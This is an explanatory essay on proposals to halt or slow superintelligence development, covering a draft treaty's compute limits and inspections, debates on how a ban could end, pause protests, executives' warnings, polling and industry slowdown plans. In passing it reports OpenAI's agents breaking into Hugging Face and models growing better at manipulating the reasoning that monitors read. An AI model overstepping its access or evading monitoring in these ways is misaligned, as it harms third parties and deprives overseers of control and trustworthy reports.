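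Scher and colleagues think a risk far smaller than the certainty in the book's title would justify a halt. If governments stop too early, people go without some benefits for a while, but development can resume later, whereas governments may have no way to undo the mistake of stopping too late. Because that mistake is so much worse, and nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, Scher and colleagues would stop well short of where they think the danger begins.

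By itself, that reasoning would have justified a halt in 2015. It also needs a reason to think the danger is close, which short timelines provide. Scher and colleagues observe that in five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They argue that another few years of similar progress might take it well beyond human level in nearly every field. Their proposal therefore relies much more on a forecast than the one-sentence statement does.

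### What the draft treaty would forbid

A treaty has to forbid things that inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody would want to test directly. They therefore add a presumption that anyone who breaks the limits on development without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restricts smaller ones. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and give written approval, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty also forbids further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them with published weights. Governments cannot recall published weights,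 but they could prevent large modifications to them.

Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, and to bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. The threshold also fits the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic pace, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster of that size could finish a small training run but would complete a forbidden one very slowly. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

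Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were being used. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train new models. Operators would have to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not determine. The treaty would also require tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. Building all this quickly would be a separate difficulty for governments.

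The limits on research are more contentious. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training that is spread out to avoid monitoring, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, since a jump could make a safe cap on computation far too high within a month. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

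To enforce these limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier models. Monitoring that many people seems manageable, but some 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic skills in the field. A government might well notice a big laboratory that kept working in secret, but it would be much less likely to notice a few people developing a wholly different kind of AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would not survive if such a project succeeded.

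Violators would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. This keeps the most controversial part of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, but a strike would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

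### Why not wait, or pause for less time?

Scher and colleagues answer the suggestion to pause later partly with their point about unpredictability. They also argue that delay would make a halt harder to enforce, because there would be more chips in more places and governments that came to see superintelligence as strategically valuable might build secret facilities. Governments probably had not built such facilities by 2025.

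Scher and colleagues are less sure how long the halt should last. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a pause lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, since AI could soon take over the research on making AI safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI systems might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. A stronger system would have a better chance, but building it would mean taking the risk that the research was supposed to remove. They call the plan to automate safety research an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim that it must fail.

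### Who would declare it safe?

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would declare a broad scientific consensus or what counts as "broad". The field is far from consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. The signatories also have no agreed standard of safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed because he wants the risk to be very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence. Others could accept a risk of one in a hundred or only one in a million, and the stricter standard might take decades longer to meet.

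Scher and colleagues suggest that a consensus might rest on a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. They would also like development to resume inside a single project under global monitoring. The treaty's legal text includes none of these conditions. It gives the power to relax the limits to a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, so in practice these two governments would declare the consensus.

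Years of success with weaker systems also cannot show that anyone has solved the hardest problems if, as Yudkowsky and Soares's side maintains, those problems appear only in systems far stronger than the treaty allows. Accepting their case for the ban therefore makes it harder to say what evidence should end it. The treaty makes a limited exception by letting its technical body authorise larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. Raising the cap a little at a time, as Finke envisages, would also help, because each step would test safety methods on a slightly stronger system.

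Finke's July 2026 paper is the most careful attempt to work out how a prohibition could end. It considers a council of experts that might estimate, for example, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more cautious, and they would be reluctant to let it overrule them. A narrower approach would have the council confirm that a list of technical problems had been solved, similar to the prize problems in mathematics. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a system obeys certain safety rules, or explain all its outputs by identifying the concepts it uses internally.

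A practical test of resistance to misuse can mislead, though it sounds more attainable. In an example Finke gives, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output on all ten test cases, and none managed it. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits on a false assurance. AI companies would stand to gain or lose a great deal of money on such a test, so they would try to pass it whether or not it measured safety. People who wanted to keep the ban could also cheat, for example by causing an AI accident if lifting the ban depended on a period without one.

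Finke rates the possible conditions on how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
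| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

The statement's first condition falls under the row on progress, which scores best on the quality Finke considers most important. But it has no good precedent, and its "medium" rating for verification looks generous because nobody has yet written down what would count as enough.

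Finke's own recommendation, a five-year term that the parties could extend by two years, postpones the problem. A new organisation would meanwhile draft conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The timetable is workable, but it reverses what the Statement on Superintelligence asks for. Under the statement, the ban stays in place while disagreement continues, whereas Finke's agreement could lapse because its members failed to agree on what safety means, even if the danger is as great as before.

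The two designs differ in the same way over withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice and surrender the chips. Governments would probably find Finke's agreement easier both to sign and to abandon.

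### Barnett's warning about a permanent ban

Barnett has the opposite worry, that nobody would ever lift the ban. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no predictable end. Some moratoriums do end quickly, as did the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms). But the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests led to a lasting treaty, and Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

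Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to go the second way. A main fear about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even under close inspection, so it might take developers decades, or even centuries, to prove a system safe. A growing overhang would make governments more nervous about ending the pause. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, might also support the pause. The 2025 coalition includes people who object to superintelligence on principle, which makes this last point more plausible than it was when Barnett wrote.

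Barnett's second argument is that a long ban would need more and more surveillance. He inferred from a common estimate of the human brain's computing that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so in time almost anyone could afford it. The rewards for cheating would be enormous, and governments have not even eliminated tax havens. Barnett concluded that only a world government, and plausibly a global police state, could maintain a ban for more than a few decades, though he was unsure of this. He also considered the delay to cures and prosperity a serious harm in itself.

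Barnett's 10²⁴ is also the treaty's upper limit, so if he is right about the brain, the treaty would eventually permit monitored training runs large enough for human-level AI. Scher and colleagues agree with him about where the trend leads, writing that consumer computers would become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible, so they want to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed annual progress from threefold to 1.3-fold (an invented figure), better algorithms would close the gap between the treaty's two main thresholds in more than 17 years instead of a little over four. So the treaty might avoid mass surveillance for a long time by closely monitoring a few thousand researchers, but only if that monitoring worked.

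Scher and colleagues respond to the objection about authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse. The nuclear comparison is reasonable, although much AI research needs only a computer and an idea, not the scarce materials involved in nuclear research.

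Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who debated the question with Barnett, thought a global police state extremely unlikely because people and governments would sooner let the pause lapse. If so, the ban is less of a threat to liberty but also less likely to last. Barnett had anticipated this and said his argument counted against a long ban either way. Stein-Perlman's better point was that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause does not depend on getting an indefinite one. David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, denied that a ban has to be all or nothing. He compared it to forbidding nuclear explosions while allowing laboratory work. Regulators would approve particular kinds of AI as researchers showed them to be safe. He also argued that governments should build the means to stop AI before they know whether they will need it.

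Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence in 2023 fell far short of showing that, and he preferred to make AI companies carry liability insurance and obtain licences before deploying powerful systems. By September 2026, Aguirre was also asking for licences and liability, along with a halt to recursive self-improvement. But Aguirre wants companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it, and again before they release it. If no company can give that guarantee, this licensing system becomes an indefinite ban, which Barnett had described as one route to a permanent pause.

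## Pause campaigns and the forecasts of AI executives

Protest groups began demonstrating for a pause within months of the 2023 letter. The best known is PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models until developers know how to control them. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK.

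PauseAI UK says that, as of spring 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, the group and several partners led more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest yet to focus on AI. In November, nearly 1,000 people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. This is fast growth for a group that spends about £100,000 a year, though 1,000 people is a small crowd for a national political protest.

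American campaigners have drawn on bigger organisations. A group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside the Dreamforce software conference in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The campaign group Irreplaceable recruited 18 partners, including the Women's March and National Nurses United, for a "Freeze AI" walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* takes as its model the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York, a thousand times as many as joined PauseAI's largest march.

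Many of the marchers have worries that do not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, so the size of a march is a poor guide to how many people believe in short timelines. PauseAI's main partner in February, Pull the Plug, campaigns against the harms of AI products already in use. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organisation, telling the crowd that they disagreed about a good deal but had all concluded that AI should slow down. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 5 December, Pull the Plug and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion brought hundreds more to Downing Street, partly to protest against the energy that data centres use.

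PauseAI UK collected signatures from 63 politicians on an open letter, and it proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. No company has paused as a result. The nearest thing to a concession from the industry came in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. PauseAI cited this as a sign that a pause is more likely than people think. But Hassabis's position had not changed much. He had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a pause would be useless unless the whole world, including China, took part.

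### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on AGI and breaks the law to press for it. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, of trespass, unlawful assembly and two other offences (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026).

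Kaufmyn had hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman, apparently to have him testify about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Pause campaigners often cite AI executives on these dangers.

In September 2025 another Stop AI activist, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. He ended it after 30 days without a response from Dario Amodei, because his body was starting to shut down. Two men also fasted outside Google DeepMind in London that month. They wanted Hassabis to commit to stopping if the other big companies did. He said something close to that in Davos four months later, though there is no evidence that the fast influenced him.

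Stop AI has won no concessions through any of this, and it has had internal trouble. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities linked to an activist. Stop AI said the activist had assaulted a fellow member and had since separated from the group, according to Particle News' *OpenAI protest leader jailed as Stop AI trial delayed in San Francisco*.

### ControlAI's work on lawmakers

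ControlAI spends much of its effort persuading legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff have briefed more than 400 legislators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives and works with journalists and video makers. Its case depends heavily on short timelines. It warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method to control it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

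By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* notes that the group recruited them almost entirely by approaching strangers. But the statement asks Britain for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is a milder request than a ban. A letter that ControlAI published in September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back a bill that would prohibit superintelligence. They make up roughly one in twenty members of the two houses.

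ControlAI can still point to more results than the other groups. ControlAI (2026) says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. It also advised on an amendment that would let the British government shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and says more than ten MPs support the amendment. The government declined to back the bill on superintelligence, so ControlAI has not won the ban it seeks.

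### Coxon's resignation

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that bill on 8 September 2026. The same day, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In a second post, which contained the warning about the end of the decade, he added that this was not a marketing stunt.

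Within nine days the first post had 172 million views and the second 26.6 million, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, so the number of people who read it carefully will be far lower. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's posts that Coxon was right, and put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%. That reply had 42.7 million views.

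Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in the days that followed, and the group protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. Miller said the message had suddenly clicked. Coxon was only one cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and people were already uneasy. Most of the new supporters did not march. If at least 20,000 people signed up, the November crowd was at most a twentieth of that number.

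Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Mok thought the statements almost seemed coordinated, and warned that the executives had competitive, financial and political interests as well as fears about safety.

### What the executives said, and what campaigners make of it

ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* is a long list of dated quotations from company heads and scientists. Irreplaceable used a shorter list to advertise its walkout. These six statements show how the campaigns use such material:

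| Who and when | Statement | Where it first appeared | Who quotes it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" | Statement from the Center for AI Safety | PauseAI | A pause is the only sensible option |
| Musk, March 2025 | Annihilation is "20% likely, maybe 10%", in 5 to 10 years | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence |
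| Altman, June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | His essay *The Gentle Singularity* | ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Amodei, September 2025 | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | An Axios conference in Washington | ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models | His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Irreplaceable | Freeze AI now |
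| Altman, 14 September 2026 | "we could lose control of the future to AI" | A post on X | Irreplaceable | Freeze AI now |

Only Musk attaches a date to a catastrophe. Altman's "takeoff" is a claim about how fast AI is improving, and he made it in a cheerful essay about the good that superintelligence could do. Amodei's 25% has no deadline, and "badly" could cover much more than extinction. To argue that a catastrophe may be close, the campaigns have to combine one person's forecast of progress with another's estimate of the danger.

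### The argument from admission

The campaigners' reasoning resembles a rule of evidence in many courts, which give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it:

1. AI executives have more to lose from a halt than almost anyone.
2. They therefore have a motive to deny that AI is dangerous or that the danger is close.
3. They say that it is dangerous and that powerful AI is close.
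4. So their warnings are more credible than the same words from a campaigner.
5. So governments should halt AI development.

An executive's admission that the danger is near is weaker evidence the more likely he would be to make it if it were false. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is near, and that an executive is six times as likely to warn of it if it is near as if it isn't. A warning then raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. But if warnings also help executives raise money, an executive might be only one and a half times as likely to give one when the danger is near, and the probability would rise only to about 14%. More quotations add less evidence than they seem to, because most come from the same few people, who read and answer each other.

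The objection that executives' forecasts attract investment is important, and it is right about forecasts of progress. TIME (2025) reported that Altman and Musk expected AI to do most cognitive work at least as well as people within four years, in a year when companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology. An executive who needs that kind of money has a strong incentive to say that the reward is close, so a statement like "The takeoff has started" is hardly an admission.

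Warnings of extinction are different, since they invite regulation and may frighten customers. Some people in the field still regard them as exaggerated or strategic, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The warnings can make a product sound powerful, and new rules might hold back smaller rivals. But if they were simply good marketing, other technology companies should have used them too, and most of those companies' leaders dismissed the idea of extinction in 2023 and 2024. The timing also counts against a pure sales motive, because in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

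Employees are more credible than their bosses in some respects. Coxon gave up his job to speak, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. However, people who already fear AI often choose to work on making it safe, so it is not very surprising that Hubinger, an alignment researcher, fears it. Coxon's warning is stronger evidence because his job was to make models more capable.

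The last step of the argument has a different problem, because the executives it cites reject its conclusion. On a page headed "Freeze AI Now", Irreplaceable quotes Amodei's call to slow down, although he explicitly opposes a halt. Anyone who trusts him about the danger has to explain why he is wrong about the remedy. Campaigners can answer that a halt would cost Anthropic dearly, so its chief executive would probably oppose one whether or not it was a good idea, which makes his opposition weak evidence. That answer is consistent, but campaigners still have to make the case for a halt themselves. Some campaigners think the industry's own proposals are too timid. In *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (Wright, 2026), Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, discussed whether the employees' petition asked for too little.

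### Different words for different machines

The forecasters are predicting different things, so a list of their forecasts can suggest more agreement than there is. In January 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive within three years. Altman and Musk were talking about AI that could do most work at a computer. A year later, Musk was confident that by 2030 AI would exceed "the intelligence of all humans combined", which nobody knows how to measure. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, but most of the people it quotes are talking about ability rather than power.

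One of these forecasts could turn out right and another wrong. An AI that did every office job would transform the economy but might not be able to overpower a state. Musk's forecast, though much vaguer than Legg's, therefore gives more support to ControlAI's warning that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

The shifting meanings are less of a problem for campaigners who make weaker claims. An early PauseAI article, for example, argued only that there was a "small but realistic chance" that superintelligence was very close.

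PauseAI's claim is compatible with most definitions and forecasts, and it may justify a halt if the possible loss is large enough.

### Lost hedges

Some claims became stronger as people repeated them. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for the next decade, which runs to about 2036. Coxon wrote of the end of this decade and gave no probability. Ten days later, Foot's article combined the two into warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) presented one researcher's figure as a "Scientists' Warning" in its headline.

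Campaigners do this too. ControlAI's front page claims that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement listed both as global priorities but didn't call them equal, although The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* described it much as ControlAI does. Irreplaceable cut Altman's post after the first of the two ways he thought AI could go very badly, leaving out the second.

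In a February press release, PauseAI quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. But most researchers in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance below 10%. In the same release, Miller spoke of a "scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be catastrophic. PauseAI is more careful in a flyer, where it concedes that experts such as Yann LeCun disagree but argues that ignoring the warnings would be reckless anyway. Exaggerating expert agreement makes campaigners easier to dismiss, and their argument works just as well without it.

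### How good the forecasts have been

Executives might have an interest in predicting fast progress and still be right. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, tested this in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts. Company leaders had slightly overestimated progress, while nearly everyone else had underestimated it. AI experts were more accurate than the public or superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events).

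Some of the forecasts were much too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd expected faster progress than most people, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

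This record is good evidence against dismissing the executives' timelines as sales talk. A listener who discounted them heavily would have made worse predictions than one who discounted them slightly. But revenue and test scores are easy to check, and 18 months is a short time. Nobody can check Musk's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of annihilation in the same way, because the world's survival would be consistent with it. The record therefore supports the executives' claims about the speed of AI progress much more than their claims about its danger.

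### What the public wants

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, published a poll on 8 October 2026 in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too fast". People who gave that answer don't necessarily support a pause, since they might want only stricter rules or the kind of pacing that Amodei proposes.

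Polls specifically about a halt have also found majorities in favour, some of them narrow. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported pausing the development of large-scale AI systems, while the pollster YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute's later polls found somewhat more support for a conditional prohibition, which is easier to agree with than an immediate stop and which the institute was campaigning for.

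In October 2023, ControlAI and YouGov found that 60% of people polled in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023). At least 14% therefore wanted to prevent such AI but didn't support the ban, perhaps because they doubted it would work.

Fear of extinction is also widespread. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and it may have been raised by Coxon's posts, which were circulating widely that month. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to name the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI. None of these questions covered when people expected dangerous AI to arrive,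 so the polls show broad support for slowing down but not that short timelines are the reason.

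## Executives who want to slow down but not stop

Dario Amodei argued against a pause throughout 2026, but by the end of the year he wanted much stricter limits on AI than he had at the start. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only one or two years away. He still opposed a halt because he thought that rivals would continue if one developer stopped, and that nobody could enforce a wider halt. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", since regulation often backfires and people who doubted the danger might be right. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but he wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" first.

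In June, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could seriously threaten computer security, Amodei went further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposed regulating such models as governments regulate aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei reserved tougher measures for a time when AI resembled nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. Anthropic also published a paper that month on recursive self-improvement that raised temporary halts as an option.

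### The employees' letter

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that some pause campaigners worried was too timid. They said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said each company and country faced too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

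The letter from AI company employees asked for a way to slow AI down but left open whether anyone should use it, which made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about timelines. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) instead described the letter as urging the government to slow AI down. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing a way to slow down themselves before the government got involved.

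### Pachocki's argument from defence

Pachocki went further in September in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, quotes him as having "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but thought this wouldn't be enough without wider measures, including international coordination.

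One of his reasons for alarm was that OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and this is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI must not scare us") summarises Pachocki's explanation: models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and stronger pre-training lets them think well without writing anything down.

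Yet Pachocki also saw a case for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argued that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Aligned AI would secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

The argument works well against a company slowing down alone, because attackers might soon have better models than the defenders. It is weaker against a coordinated slowdown, which would slow the improvement of attackers' models too. Defenders can also do a lot with the models they already have. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that its own models had done much of the work of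 finding them.

Huxiu's commentary argues that Pachocki's position is contradictory because it requires OpenAI to be fastest for defence while everyone slows down for safety. It predicts that only the first will happen. That prediction was too cynical, since OpenAI did halt some of its training later that month. Its other objection is harder to answer. Pachocki hopes that automated researchers will solve alignment, so OpenAI would be using a system it doesn't understand to work out how to understand such systems.

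An automated alignment researcher would also need much the same skills as an AI that improves AI. Pachocki disclosed that OpenAI had chosen not to focus on improving its models at mathematics research, because it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz would have preferred the opposite choice. OpenAI was automating more of its research while Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for a slowdown. On the day of his essay, the company reported that its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

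### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei attributed his new position to AI's growing role in its own development and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

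This was less of a reversal than it looked. In January he had said he would support stronger action if the evidence got stronger, and by September he thought it had. But he had argued against a halt because of rivals and the difficulty of enforcement, and neither of his reasons in September made it any easier to stop China or inspect a data centre. That helps to explain why he became much more worried without coming to support a pause.

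The September plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets outside experts work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.
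2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

The first step makes the others possible, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and in October brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The second step needs help from governments, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back products.

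### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time, and he thinks the 2023 letter failed that test. He writes that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he now puts great value on an extra year or two.

This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also sought time for regulators, auditors and lawmakers. Amodei's June essay supports the letter on that point. He complained that Congress can take several years to act, and worried that the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology. Governments could have used an extra year in 2023 to catch up even if alignment researchers had learned nothing from it. Amodei could reply that most policymakers would have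 wasted the year, since he could hardly persuade them to do anything at the time. He may be right, but then politics was an obstacle in 2023 as well as weak models.

### What the other executives agreed to

Parekh writes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman, Musk and Hassabis in endorsing the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, disagreed. Anthropic made the only commitment in the essay, which was to let in evaluators. The other steps required governments to act first, and Amodei had ruled out a halt to training, so other chief executives could endorse the whole essay without changing what their companies did.

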